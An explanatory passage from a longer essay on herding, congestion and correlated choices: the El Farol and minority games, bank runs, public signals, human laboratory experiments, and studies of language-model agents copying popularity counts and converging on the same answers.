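Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, studied how agents might forecast the size of a crowd when it depends on their own forecasts. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They don't confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Anyone who expects fewer than 60 goes. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect fewer than 60, all 100 go, and if they all expect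 60 or more, nobody does.

Arthur simulated people who each had a handful of forecasting rules, drawn at random from several dozen. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the same as five weeks ago. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. On average, 60 percent of the rules in use predicted attendance below 60 and 40 percent predicted attendance above it, though people kept changing which rule they used.

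This balance corrects itself. If 70 percent of the rules in use predicted a crowd for some time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then prove accurate, so more people would follow them and go. Regular cycles disappeared for a similar reason, because people who expected a crowd after seeing one three weeks earlier stayed at home.

All this depends on people having different rules. Arthur asks what would happen if everyone had the same set. They would all keep the same scores and so, ties aside, trust the same rule, and attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. Better reasoning would not prevent this if everyone reasoned the same way. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) observes that rational agents with the same tools of analysis, and no way to randomise, all make the same wrong decision.

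An average attendance of 60 is also weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, show that even simple automata with no intelligence can produce this average. A bar that all 100 people attend three weeks in five and nobody attends the other two also averages 60. Telling good coordination from bad requires measuring how much attendance varies from week to week.

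### The minority game

Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to a simpler game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players, N, each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. This is an anti-coordination game, in which players do best by choosing differently from one another. Everyone sees which side won each of the last m rounds, but not by how much. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after every possible history of those m rounds. With m = 3, there are eight histories and 256 possible tables. Each player receives a few tables at random, keeps them throughout the game, and in each round uses the one that would have picked the winning side most often so far.

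The usual measure of failure is volatility, the standard deviation of the number of players on a given side, because large swings leave few winners. If 101 players choose by tossing coins, volatility is about 5. *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, by Savit, Manuca and Riolo, gave 101 players two tables each and varied the memory m. With short memory, volatility was far above the coin-tossing level. It was lowest at m = 6, where the players did better than coin tossers even though they didn't communicate. As memory grew longer, volatility rose slowly back toward 5.

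Savit and colleagues found that volatility squared, divided by N, depends almost entirely on 2ᵐ/N, the number of possible histories per player, and is lowest when 2ᵐ/N is near one half. A larger population therefore needs a longer memory to do equally well. Volatility grows in proportion to N when memory is too short, but only with the square root of N when memory is long, as it would if players chose by coin toss.

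The excess volatility at short memory comes from the same overshooting as in the route example. Suppose side A happens to win after a certain history. Every table that listed A for that history gains a point. When the history next appears, players prefer those tables, and a player with two tables chooses B only if both list B, which is true of one player in four. About 75 percent therefore choose A and lose. The tables that listed B now gain a point, the scores even out, and the cycle can begin again. With three tables per player, seven eighths would choose A. This fits Challet and Zhang's finding that players did worse when they had more tables, though Challet and Zhang attributed this to players switching too often.

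Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, explain the whole curve by counting how many players use each table and how many use its exact opposite. If 20 players use a table and 20 use its opposite, their choices cancel out. If 35 use the table and 5 use its opposite, that pair of tables adds 225 to the variance, which by itself would give a standard deviation of 15.

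When memory is short, there are few substantially different tables. Many players use the best-scoring one, and hardly anyone uses its opposite, which has the worst score. For 101 players with two tables each and m = 2, Hart and colleagues' formulas give a volatility between about 10 and 14.5. Near m = 6, a popular table's opposite tends to be popular too, so the two groups' choices largely cancel out. At m = 10, there are so many tables that few players share one, and their choices are much like coin tosses.

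Challet and Zhang also added imitation by replacing the worst player every so often with a copy of the best. When the copy sometimes received one new table, swings shrank over time. When copying was perfect, eventually all players were clones and the swings became enormous. Imitation had created a monoculture, and its members failed together even though none could see what another was about to do.

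Challet and Zhang interpreted longer memory as greater intelligence, and in mixed populations the players with longer memories won more often. Cavagna disputed this interpretation in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* by replacing the true history with random numbers. Volatility stayed the same as long as every player saw the same numbers. When each player saw a different invented history, the population behaved as if each player were choosing at random. On this account, memory matters because its length determines how many different tables exist, and the history has an effect because all players react to it at once.

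Later papers contradict the strong form of that claim. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* finds a systematic, measurable difference between real and invented histories, and *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* finds an effect on volatility when memory is short relative to the population. But the first paper accepts that the two versions behave in qualitatively similar ways, so a signal with no useful information can still synchronise agents.

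### How small correlations add up

The pairwise correlation between agents' choices determines how much total demand varies. Suppose each of N agents requests one unit of a resource with probability p. A single request has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus one covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. If every pair has correlation r, each covariance is rp(1 − p), so the total has variance

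Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to explain why small groups of language models playing El Farol overloaded the resource more often than random choice would have.

With N = 100 and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 5 if agents choose independently and about 16.5 if r is 0.1. An r of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair, but it almost doubles the variance. The volatility of 10 to 14.5 in the minority game at m = 2 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.03 to 0.07.

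Adding more agents smooths demand only if their choices are independent. For independent agents, the standard deviation is 5 percent of the population when N is 100 and 0.5 percent when N is 10,000. At r = 0.1, it is about 16 percent in both cases. The formula gives the same result whether agents copy one another, react to the same public signal or run the same model, so measuring r does not identify the cause of the correlation.

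Correlation can go much further above zero than below it. A variance can't be negative, so r can't be below −1/(N − 1). For 100 agents that limit is about −0.01, and at the limit total demand never varies. An organiser could achieve this by dealing 50 "request" cards and 50 "wait" cards at random each day. Knowing one agent's card barely helps to predict another's, yet the total number of requests is always 50. Strong negative correlation is possible between two agents but not throughout a large group, because two agents who each do the opposite of a third must match one another.

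Perfect coordination and coin tossing therefore look almost identical in pairwise comparisons of agents. Over 100 rounds, the estimated correlation between two agents has a standard error of about 0.1, ten times the difference in correlation between the two cases. The variance of the total easily distinguishes the two cases.

The formula does not determine how often a resource is overloaded. Suppose the resource can serve 60 of the 100 agents. If the agents toss independent coins every day, demand exceeds 60 on about 2 percent of days. If they all follow a single shared coin on one day in ten and toss independent coins on the rest, r is 0.1 and overload occurs on about 7 percent of days, usually with all 100 agents requesting the resource. If each agent instead follows the shared coin with probability 0.32 every day and its own coin otherwise, r is again 0.1, but overload occurs on about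 43 percent of days and is usually mild.

When average demand equals capacity, positive correlation can make the worst overloads larger without making overload much more likely. With room for 50, independent agents already overload the resource on 46 percent of days, and that figure hardly changes in the example with one shared day in ten. Mori and Johnson infer that correlation makes overload more likely in this case, but that doesn't follow from the variance alone.

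### Runs on a fund

When agents gain by matching each other, a forecast they share is self-fulfilling. Suppose each investor in a fund can withdraw $100 today or wait and receive $125. The fund has enough cash to pay a share L of its investors today. If more than that withdraw, it has to sell its assets at a heavy loss, and those who waited get nothing. For simplicity, assume everyone who withdraws still gets $100.

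If L is 0.7 and everyone knows it, there are two equilibria. In one, investors expect the others to wait, so they all wait and receive $125. In the other, they expect the others to withdraw, so they all withdraw and the fund fails. Diamond and Dybvig gave the classic account of bank runs along these lines in 1983. Equilibria under complementarity differ in what the whole group does, rather than in which agent takes which place, as they do under congestion.

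A little private uncertainty can remove the ambiguity. In a global game, introduced by Carlsson and van Damme in 1993, each investor receives a private signal of L with its own small error. Some funds are so weak that withdrawing is best whatever others do, and some are so strong that waiting is best whatever others do. An investor whose signal is just above the weak range knows that many others may have signals inside it, and so withdraws. That gives investors with slightly higher signals a reason to withdraw too, and the reasoning repeats for higher signals still. Similar reasoning starts from the strong funds and works downward, which leaves a single cutoff: investors withdraw if their signals are below it and wait if their signals are above it.

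To find the cutoff, consider an investor whose signal is right at it. With no other information about L, this investor can't tell whether its signal is high or low compared with everyone else's, so the share of investors with lower signals, all of whom withdraw, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If errors are tiny, the chance that this share stays below L is L. Waiting is then worth $125 × L on average, which equals $100 when L is 0.8.

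A fund with L = 0.7 therefore fails because almost every investor withdraws, although it could have paid 70 percent of them. At L = 0.9, almost everyone waits. These investors never see one another's choices and make independent errors, yet a small fall in L from just above 0.8 to just below it makes nearly all of them withdraw instead of wait.

The argument holds only if each investor has some information that the others lack. If they all ran the same model on the same data, and knew it, each could work out the others' estimates, and both equilibria would be possible again. A sufficiently precise public forecast of L has the same effect.

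### Too much weight on public signals

Public information can also distort choices when there is only one equilibrium. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin consider agents who each pick a number and want it to be close both to an unknown true value and to the average of the others' numbers. Each agent sees a private signal of the true value, and they all see the same public signal.

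Suppose the public and private signals are equally precise and agents care equally about accuracy and matching others. An agent interested only in accuracy would give each signal a weight of one half. But the public signal is a better guide to what others will pick, because they see it too, so in equilibrium agents give it a weight of two thirds. Errors in private signals cancel out across agents, so the average choice is off by two thirds of the public signal's error.

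In general, the public signal's weight is α/[α + (1 − w)β], where w is the weight agents put on matching, and α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals (one divided by the variance of the error). Publishing a signal can make agents less accurate. Suppose w is 3/4 and the typical error is 0.25 for a private signal and 1 for the public one. Without the public signal, the average squared error is 0.0625. With it, agents give the public signal a weight of 20 percent, although accuracy alone would justify about 6 percent, and the average squared error rises to 0.08.

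Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that making a public signal more precise does harm only under unusual conditions. In this model, a small gain in its precision can reduce accuracy only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. Publishing a signal where there was none reduces accuracy more easily. With w at 3/4, as in the example, it does so whenever private signals are more than twice as precise as the public one. When the public signal is at least as precise as the private ones, agents still give it too much weight and err together, but they are closer to the truth than without it. Morris and Shin's measure of welfare also assumes that matching has no value to the group, which suits traders guessing one another's moves better than firms that need a common standard.

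## Experiments with people

Economists have tested these models on people since the 1990s, and researchers now use the results as a benchmark for AI agents. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the cascade example into a guessing game. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns at random. Both urns held the same two kinds of ball, but a different kind made up two thirds of the balls in each. Six people took turns drawing a ball and guessing the urn. Each heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball, and a correct guess paid two dollars.

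Cascades formed readily. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reviews twelve experiments of this kind and reports that 92 percent of decisions in Anderson and Holt's basic version fitted the theory. That figure makes the theory look more accurate than it is, because the theory usually predicts that people will follow their own signal. When it predicted that they would go against their signal, they did so 73 percent of the time.

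Refusing to copy can be the right choice, since the people who guessed earlier may have been careless. To account for this, Georg Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled thirteen experiments and estimated from the data which choice paid best in each situation. When it paid to copy others against their own signal, people earned 53 percent of what they could have, barely more than by choosing at random. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. In the cascade example, a third agent with a signal for B who has seen two choices of A faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would be undecided where a rational agent would copy.

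This caution helps later participants, because people who follow their own signals reveal them. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009), in *Behavioral Social Learning*, describe the usual pattern, in which cascades start later than the theory predicts and people often break short ones. When someone breaks a cascade on the worse option, the next cascade is often on the better one. Long cascades are much harder to break. Even people with unusually accurate contrary signals go along with them, and people's confidence keeps rising as the cascade gets longer, although in theory the later choices add no information.

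Professionals seem to be even more cautious about following others. *Information Cascades*, by Alevy, Haigh and List, compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students. Drehmann and colleagues note that the traders went against their own signals less often than the students did.

People also see incomplete records of what others did. A sales count, for example, includes only those who bought. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck similarly told participants how many predecessors had invested but not how many had declined. Cascades of investing were rarer than the theory predicts, and cascades of declining also occurred, although the theory rules them out.

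### Rewards and penalties for matching

Drehmann and colleagues tested directly how payoff externalities change copying. More than 2,400 people took part in these treatments on a website over about six weeks in 2002. They included 267 McKinsey consultants, and more than 40 percent of all participants had a PhD or were working toward one. In most groups, twenty people chose in turn between two investments, A and B, one of which paid 10 points and the other nothing. Everyone knew that A had a 55 percent chance of being the one that paid. Each person also saw all earlier choices and received a private tip that was right 60 percent of the time. Points served as tickets in a lottery with prizes of 1,000 euros.

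In the basic treatment, where nobody's choice affected anyone else's payoff, 66 percent of decisions fitted the theory. When the theory predicted that people would go against their tip, they did so only 34 percent of the time. These figures rose to 78 and 45 percent when A and B were equally likely to be good and tips were right 66 percent of the time. Large groups also made the task harder. Among the first six people in each group, 82 percent of decisions fitted the theory, which is closer to the earlier laboratory results.

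Distrust of earlier participants explains only part of this. In another treatment, people saw all the earlier tips as well as the choices, so they did not have to guess how well others had reasoned. When people should have gone against their own tip, the share who did so rose only from 34 to 41 percent. But among the consultants it rose from 16 to 52 percent, which suggests they doubted their colleagues' judgement.

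People do not always give their own information too much weight, either. A first mover with a tip for B should choose B, because B then has a 55 percent chance of being good. Only 54 percent did so, and the rest stayed too close to the initial odds. A second mover with a tip for B who has seen someone choose A should choose A, yet 82 percent chose B. Taken at face value, seeing someone choose A made people with a tip for B less likely to choose A, although there was no crowd to avoid. This is weak evidence of anti-imitation, because probably only about twenty second movers were in that position. The result does suggest that people discount another person's choice more than they discount a stated probability.

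In four further treatments, payoffs depended on matching. The table shows how often a group of twenty split exactly ten to ten and the average number of runs, which are unbroken series of identical choices.

| Treatment | Effect of matching on payoff | Groups | Ten-to-ten splits | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 63 | 9% | 9.8 |
| Network | Gain 0.4 or 1 point for each other person with the same choice | 18 | 0% | 8.6 at 0.4 points, 4.5 at 1 point |
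| Follower | Gain 0.4 for each later person with the same choice | 26 | 8% | 9.6 |
| Early bird | Lose 0.4 for each earlier person with the same choice | 26 | 27% | 10.4 |
| Hipster | Lose 0.4 or 1 for each earlier match and gain as much for each later one | 18 | 61% | 11.9 at 0.4 points, 12.3 at 1 point |

If all twenty people in a group had followed only their own tips, about 12 percent of groups would have split ten to ten, and the average group would have had 10.1 runs. The results of the basic treatment are close to this baseline. So even though everyone could see every earlier choice, the groups' choices were hardly more bunched than if people had ignored one another.

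Rewards for matching changed this, and the effect depended on their size. At 1 point per match, agreeing with all nineteen others was worth 19 points, almost twice the prize for picking the good investment. The option that led after two choices nearly always won the final majority at this reward level, with a correlation of 0.86 between the early lead and the final majority. At 0.4 points per match, the correlation was only 0.28 after two choices but 0.67 after ten. In more than half of the 18 Network groups, at least sixteen of the twenty people made the same choice.

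People spread out more when they were charged for joining others. A charge of 0.4 on a prize of 10 corresponds to a congestion cost of k = 0.04 in the sequential model. If the first person chooses A, rational second and third movers also choose A whatever their tips, but the fourth follows their own tip because the charge for joining three others is just large enough to change the best choice. Cascades should therefore be short, and the observed runs were shorter than in the basic treatment. Groups also split evenly more than twice as often as they would have if everyone had followed their own tip. This suggests that seeing earlier choices helped people avoid the crowd, although no treatment imposed the charge while hiding those choices.

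The Follower and Hipster treatments tested whether people thought about those who would choose after them. In the Follower treatment, the rewards come entirely from later people, so someone who looks only at earlier choices would behave as in the basic treatment. By the same logic, that person would behave in Hipster as in Early bird. Drehmann and colleagues found no significant difference in final splits within either pair and conclude that people mostly ignored later people's choices.

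People clearly did not show extreme foresight. In one equilibrium of the Follower treatment, the first fifteen people all choose A whatever their tips, because each expects the others to join. In the experiment, runs of A averaged fewer than three people. But the evidence against milder foresight is weak, because with so few groups the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. The final splits in the Follower treatment did not differ significantly from those in the Network treatment either. The option leading after five choices also predicted the final majority much better in the Follower treatment than in the basic one, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.23. At the same charge of 0.4 points, half of the Hipster groups split ten to ten, compared with 27 percent of the Early bird groups.

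Drehmann and colleagues report how alike people's choices were in the payoff treatments, but not how often whole groups settled on the bad investment. The results therefore confirm that complementarity increases matching and congestion reduces it, but they do not show how either affects correlated failure.

Another treatment had no payoff externality but showed what each predecessor had earned in two unrelated rounds. People tended to follow the highest earner's choice, whatever their own tip. This was reasonable, since top earners picked the good investment 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the average participant. But the average participant, who could see all the earlier choices and earnings, did no better than someone following only their own tip, who could expect to be right 60 percent of the time.

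### Trading at a price that moves

In these experiments, an investment cost the same no matter how many people had chosen it. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, instead studied copying when each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. They recruited 32 employees of financial institutions in London and divided them into four groups of eight. In each round, an asset was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and each trader's private signal was right 70 percent of the time.

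Before seeing a signal, traders stated whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picked one trader, drew that trader's signal and carried out the stated decision. The others saw the trade and the new price but not the signal, and the round ended when all eight had traded. A trader who would buy after either signal is not using it. Most earlier experiments recorded only the choice made after the signal a person received, so they couldn't directly observe whether people ignored their signals.

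Each group played two treatments. In the first, the price fully reflected every earlier trade, so the theory predicts that traders always follow their signals. In the second, the pricing rule assumed only a 15 percent chance that an event had changed the asset's value, whereas traders with signals knew that one had, so the price reacted too slowly to trades. After two purchases, the price was roughly 60, but even a trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at about 69 and bought it. Herding was sometimes the best choice in this treatment, but it was never best to trade against the trend regardless of the signal.

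Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, who later gave the same task to language models, reproduce the human results.

| Stated decisions | Price adjusts fully | Price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 12.0% |
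| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | Under 1% |

Traders seldom herded when the price adjusted fully. When they planned the same trade whichever of the two signals they received, they were mostly contrarians, selling after others had bought or buying after others had sold. When the price adjusted slowly, Cipriani and Guarino found more herding, though less than the theory predicts. The contrarian trades disappeared, so the total share of plans with the same trade for both signals fell even though herding rose. In both treatments, some traders stayed out of the market when they should have traded according to the theory, so prices reflected less of their information.

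Traders who rely too much on their own signals could explain much of this pattern. Someone who ignores earlier trades values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In the first treatment, two purchases push the price to about 84, so this person sells after either signal. In the second, the price moves less and usually stays between 30 and 70, so the same person follows each signal and misses the chance to herd. The same habit would make people copy too little at a fixed price and trade against the trend when the price moves. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment recorded what traders would do but not why.

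The sample is also small, and every group played the treatments in the same order. Traders had more practice by the second treatment, which may partly explain why trades against both signals almost vanished. Practice could also explain some of the fall in contrarian trading.

### Markets and roads that fill up

When people choose simultaneously, they cannot see what others have chosen. In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market that is profitable only if few enough others enter. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) used groups of twenty. Staying out paid 1 unit, and entering paid 1 + 2(c − m), where c was the market's announced capacity and m the number who entered. At a capacity of 11, each entrant earned 3 units if ten people entered and lost 7 if fifteen did.

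The players could not communicate, but the number who entered followed the announced capacity closely from one round to the next. In 1988, Daniel Kahneman had written of a similar result that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Individual behaviour was much less orderly. People differed widely in how often they entered, and many kept switching between entering and staying out when the capacity was the same.

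The number of drivers on each road can stay stable even when many drivers keep switching. Suppose 18 drivers choose each day between a main road and a side road, and the trips take equally long when twelve use the main road and six the side road. If each driver independently picks the side road with probability one third, six drivers take it on average. On a typical day, eight drivers take a different road from the day before, but their moves in opposite directions largely cancel out.

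In an experiment by Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour*, eighteen people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n was the number of people using that road. At equilibrium, twelve people took the main road and six took the side road, and both trips took 30 units. The average number of people on each road was close to equilibrium, but people were still switching roads, and the numbers were still fluctuating, when the sessions ended.

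People had little incentive to stop switching roads. If all 18 had chosen at random with the right probabilities, the average trip would have taken about 31 units, only one more than in equilibrium. Still, the people who switched most tended to earn the least. Participants who learned the travel times on both roads switched less than those who learned only their own, and their traffic fluctuated slightly less, so shared information about congestion does not always make people overreact together.

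Selten and colleagues found two opposite responses to travel times. Direct responders tended to switch roads after a slow trip and stay after a fast one. Contrarian responders did the reverse, as someone would if they expected others to leave a slow road and move to a fast one. Suppose thirteen of eighteen people used the main road yesterday, and their trips took 32 units while trips on the side road took 27. If two direct responders leave the main road and one contrarian responder joins it, the split returns to twelve on the main road and six on the side road, even though three people have switched. As in Hu's model, contrarians steady the traffic by offsetting some of the direct responders' moves.

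People sometimes settle into fixed roles, particularly when they can see what each of the others did. Duffy and Hopkins (2005), in *Learning, Information, and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, had groups of six play a market-entry game 100 times. Players with minimal information began to approach an equilibrium only near the end. When players saw each opponent's choices, the groups settled much sooner into a pattern in which the same people always entered and the rest always stayed out. Players can learn from individual choices who is likely to enter again, which they can't learn from a total that shows only that the market was crowded. Standard learning models did not predict that seeing individual choices would help.

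### Subtracting what has already been counted

In the experiments described above, people gave others' choices too little weight. In an experiment on social mislearning by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, people gave them too much weight when many of those they observed had learned from the same sources. Each participant received a private number and had to estimate the sum of that number and all earlier participants' numbers. Most people managed this when they answered one at a time.

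In a second treatment, four people answered in each round, after seeing all answers from earlier rounds but not one another's. Suppose the four private numbers in the first round add up to 8 and those in the second round add up to 0. Each person in the second round correctly adds 8 to their own number, so their answers total 32. Someone in the third round should subtract 24 from that total, because it includes the first round's total four times instead of once, and then add their own number to the remaining 8. A person who instead adds up all eight earlier answers gets 40 rather than 8 before adding their own number.

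This subtraction is the anti-imitation that theory requires when sources overlap, and most people did not do it. Participants anti-imitated in 35 percent of the cases where the need was easiest to see and in 16 percent of cases overall. Their estimates were far too extreme, and on average they would have earned substantially more if they had ignored everyone before them.

People can give a single choice too little weight and a long run of choices too much. Suppose that in the 2/3 example each person counts every earlier choice as 0.4 of a private signal. Someone whose signal favours B then still follows it after seeing two choices of A and copies only after seeing three, one more than a rational agent would need. Only the first three choices reveal signals, so the true odds in favour of A stay at 8 to 1 however many people copy them. A newcomer who sees five choices of A estimates the odds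 at 4 to 1, which is too low, while one who sees twenty estimates them at 256 to 1, which is far too high. This rule reproduces both the late start of laboratory cascades and people's growing confidence in long ones.

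## Language-model agents shown what others chose

Seeing what others chose can change an agent's behaviour even when those choices don't affect its payoff. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this in people with Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006. Participants could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In an "independent world", they saw only the songs. In eight "influence worlds", they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each of the eight influence worlds.

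In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 168,480 language-model agents, divided equally among 13 models. They used newly generated songs so that no model would know them from training, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

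For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and sixteen influence worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of them, agents saw the titles in random order with the number of recommendations each had so far (weak influence). In the other eight, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended titles came first (strong influence). Agents took turns, and each recommendation raised the count that later agents saw.

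### Early leads that last

The counts changed what every model recommended. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world with its share in the same model's independent world. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, weighted by the shares in the influence world. It is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

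The average score under strong influence was 1.19. A population would reach that score if it gave all its recommendations to songs that had received only 30 percent of them in the independent world, while keeping those songs' shares relative to one another the same. For people, the equivalent figure is roughly 75 percent.

The worlds also ended up with different favourites. Under strong influence, about 57 percent of one world's recommendations would have had to move to other songs to match another world's shares. For two random halves of an independent world, the figure was 7 percent. Most of the variation between worlds therefore came from agents reacting to the counts.

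Early choices had a lasting effect. The table shows two correlations under strong influence. One is between the choices of the first 30 agents in a world and those of all later agents. The other is between a world's choices and those of the independent world.

| Population | First 30 agents and later agents | Influence world and independent world |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
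| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first correlation alone would exaggerate the influence of early agents, because agents with similar tastes make similar choices even without copying. The difference between the two correlations is more informative. In worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and what agents liked when left alone hardly mattered. For GPT-5, the two correlations were similar.

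Under weak influence, people mostly kept to their own tastes. The first 30 participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.32 with later choices, while choices in the influence and independent worlds had a correlation of 0.74. For 12 of the 13 models, early choices still predicted later ones better than choices in the independent worlds did.

People's choices also moved back toward the independent ranking over time. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the second half of the downloads matched that ranking better than the first half did. Under weak influence, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the language models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. GPT-5's worlds had little room to improve because they had never been far from their independent ranking, but Gemma 3 4B's were still far from theirs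 after 720 agents. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might have moved choices closer to the independent rankings.

These departures were not necessarily mistakes. An agent that has seen only titles has good reason to look at the counts, because each recommendation came from an agent that had read the lyrics. But a low count could mean either that others read the song and rejected it or that nobody opened it, since the record leaves out refusals, as in Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck's experiment with people. If agents follow the counts, unopened songs stay unread, much as Choi's unadopted technologies stay untested.

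Early leads should therefore matter more when agents can inspect fewer options, and the experiment supports this. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the models' output less random did not reduce divergence, which rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, for the eight models that answer without first reasoning at length.

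Hashemi and colleagues describe these runs of copying as cascades, but market shares cannot show whether they were information cascades in the strict sense. Agents may have kept using their own judgement of the lyrics while using the counts to choose which lyrics to read.

### Capable models copy less but start out more alike

More capable models followed the counts less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general benchmark score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged about a third as far as the other eight under strong influence. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of size or training. Developers had released stronger models than any of the 13 by the autumn of 2026, so the averages may overstate how much the best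 current agents copy.

Yet in the independent worlds, where the counts were hidden, reasoning models agreed with one another more than other models or people did. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the songs' shares are, is zero if all songs are equally popular and close to one if a single song takes everything. In these worlds it averaged 0.53 for reasoning models, 0.40 for the other models and 0.19 for people. Reasoning models copied less, but their preferences were more alike from the start, so less copying need not mean less similar behaviour. In some simulated markets, the correlation between agents rises with capability.

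The comparison with people is loose. People heard the songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded them, whereas agents read lyrics, always sampled four and made recommendations. People also tend to choose items near the top of a list, even when the order is random, and most of the models did not. Some of the human response to popularity-ordered lists was therefore probably a response to position, so the comparison may understate the gap between people and agents.

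### Numbers on a screen and opinions in conversation

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that many simulations of this kind do not measure social influence. Its name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, have memory, be controlled as little as possible by the prompt, and be unaware of the experiment's purpose. Researchers should also test realism against human data. An audit of 576 simulations found that about 91 percent broke at least one requirement. In 65 percent of cases, six frontier models given only the instructions correctly guessed what the experiment was about.

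The same team reran five published experiments, including Cho and colleagues' experiment on herding. In the original, a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the new version, the model talked with other agents for four turns and had to work out their opinions from the conversation. The researchers had told those agents which answer to favour.

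Over 2,152 questions, GPT-4o mini abandoned its first answer less often after a conversation than after reading the numbers. The odds of switching were lower by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce a 50 percent chance of switching to about 39 percent. The effect disappeared in some configurations.

*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the reported herding was probably an artefact of the method. A simpler possibility is that agents follow others less after a short conversation because they have learned less about what the others chose. A statement that ten agents chose B is unmistakable, but a short conversation may leave an agent unsure what the others think.

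Most of the six objections do not apply to the Music Lab repeat. Its agents had personas, and its counts came from earlier agents' choices, whereas Cho and colleagues had written the counts into the prompt themselves. The prompts did not tell agents to follow the counts, and the researchers compared the results with human data.

Two objections have some force. Each agent acted only once, so it had no memory of earlier rounds. Also, a list of unknown songs with popularity counts closely resembles a famous experiment, so some models may have recognised it and acted out the expected result. But the most capable models copied least. If recognition had caused the copying, they should have copied most, since newer models appear to be better at recognising experiments.

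These requirements also matter mainly when a simulation is meant to represent human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves. A shopping agent sees rating counts and best-seller labels but seldom gets to question earlier buyers, so a displayed count is more realistic for it than a conversation. The conversation experiment is closer to the situation of agents that debate one another before deciding.

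### Matching and differing without seeing the other agent

In the song and quiz experiments, agents gained nothing by matching others or by differing from them. Ballestero and colleagues rewarded some subjects for matching and others for differing, but did not show them what others chose. They asked 16 models and 301 people for answers on twelve topics, such as the name of a city, a colour or a month. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward only if they matched a partner, and the rest earned one only if they differed from a partner. The team queried each model 50 times for each topic and reward, in separate conversations, and calculated how often pairs agreed.

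| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Subjects never saw a partner's answer, so when two copies of a model agreed, it was because of shared training, shared instructions and similar reasoning about what the other would do. When subjects were rewarded for giving different answers, copies agreed as often as if each had picked at random from the same list of fewer than four answers. The equivalent list for people would have 25 answers.

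Most models responded to the rewards. Copies of 12 of the 16 models agreed more often when rewarded for matching than with no reward, and copies of 15 agreed less often when rewarded for differing. The size of the effect varied widely. With a reward for differing, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 percent. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, about as often as with a reward for matching or with no reward.

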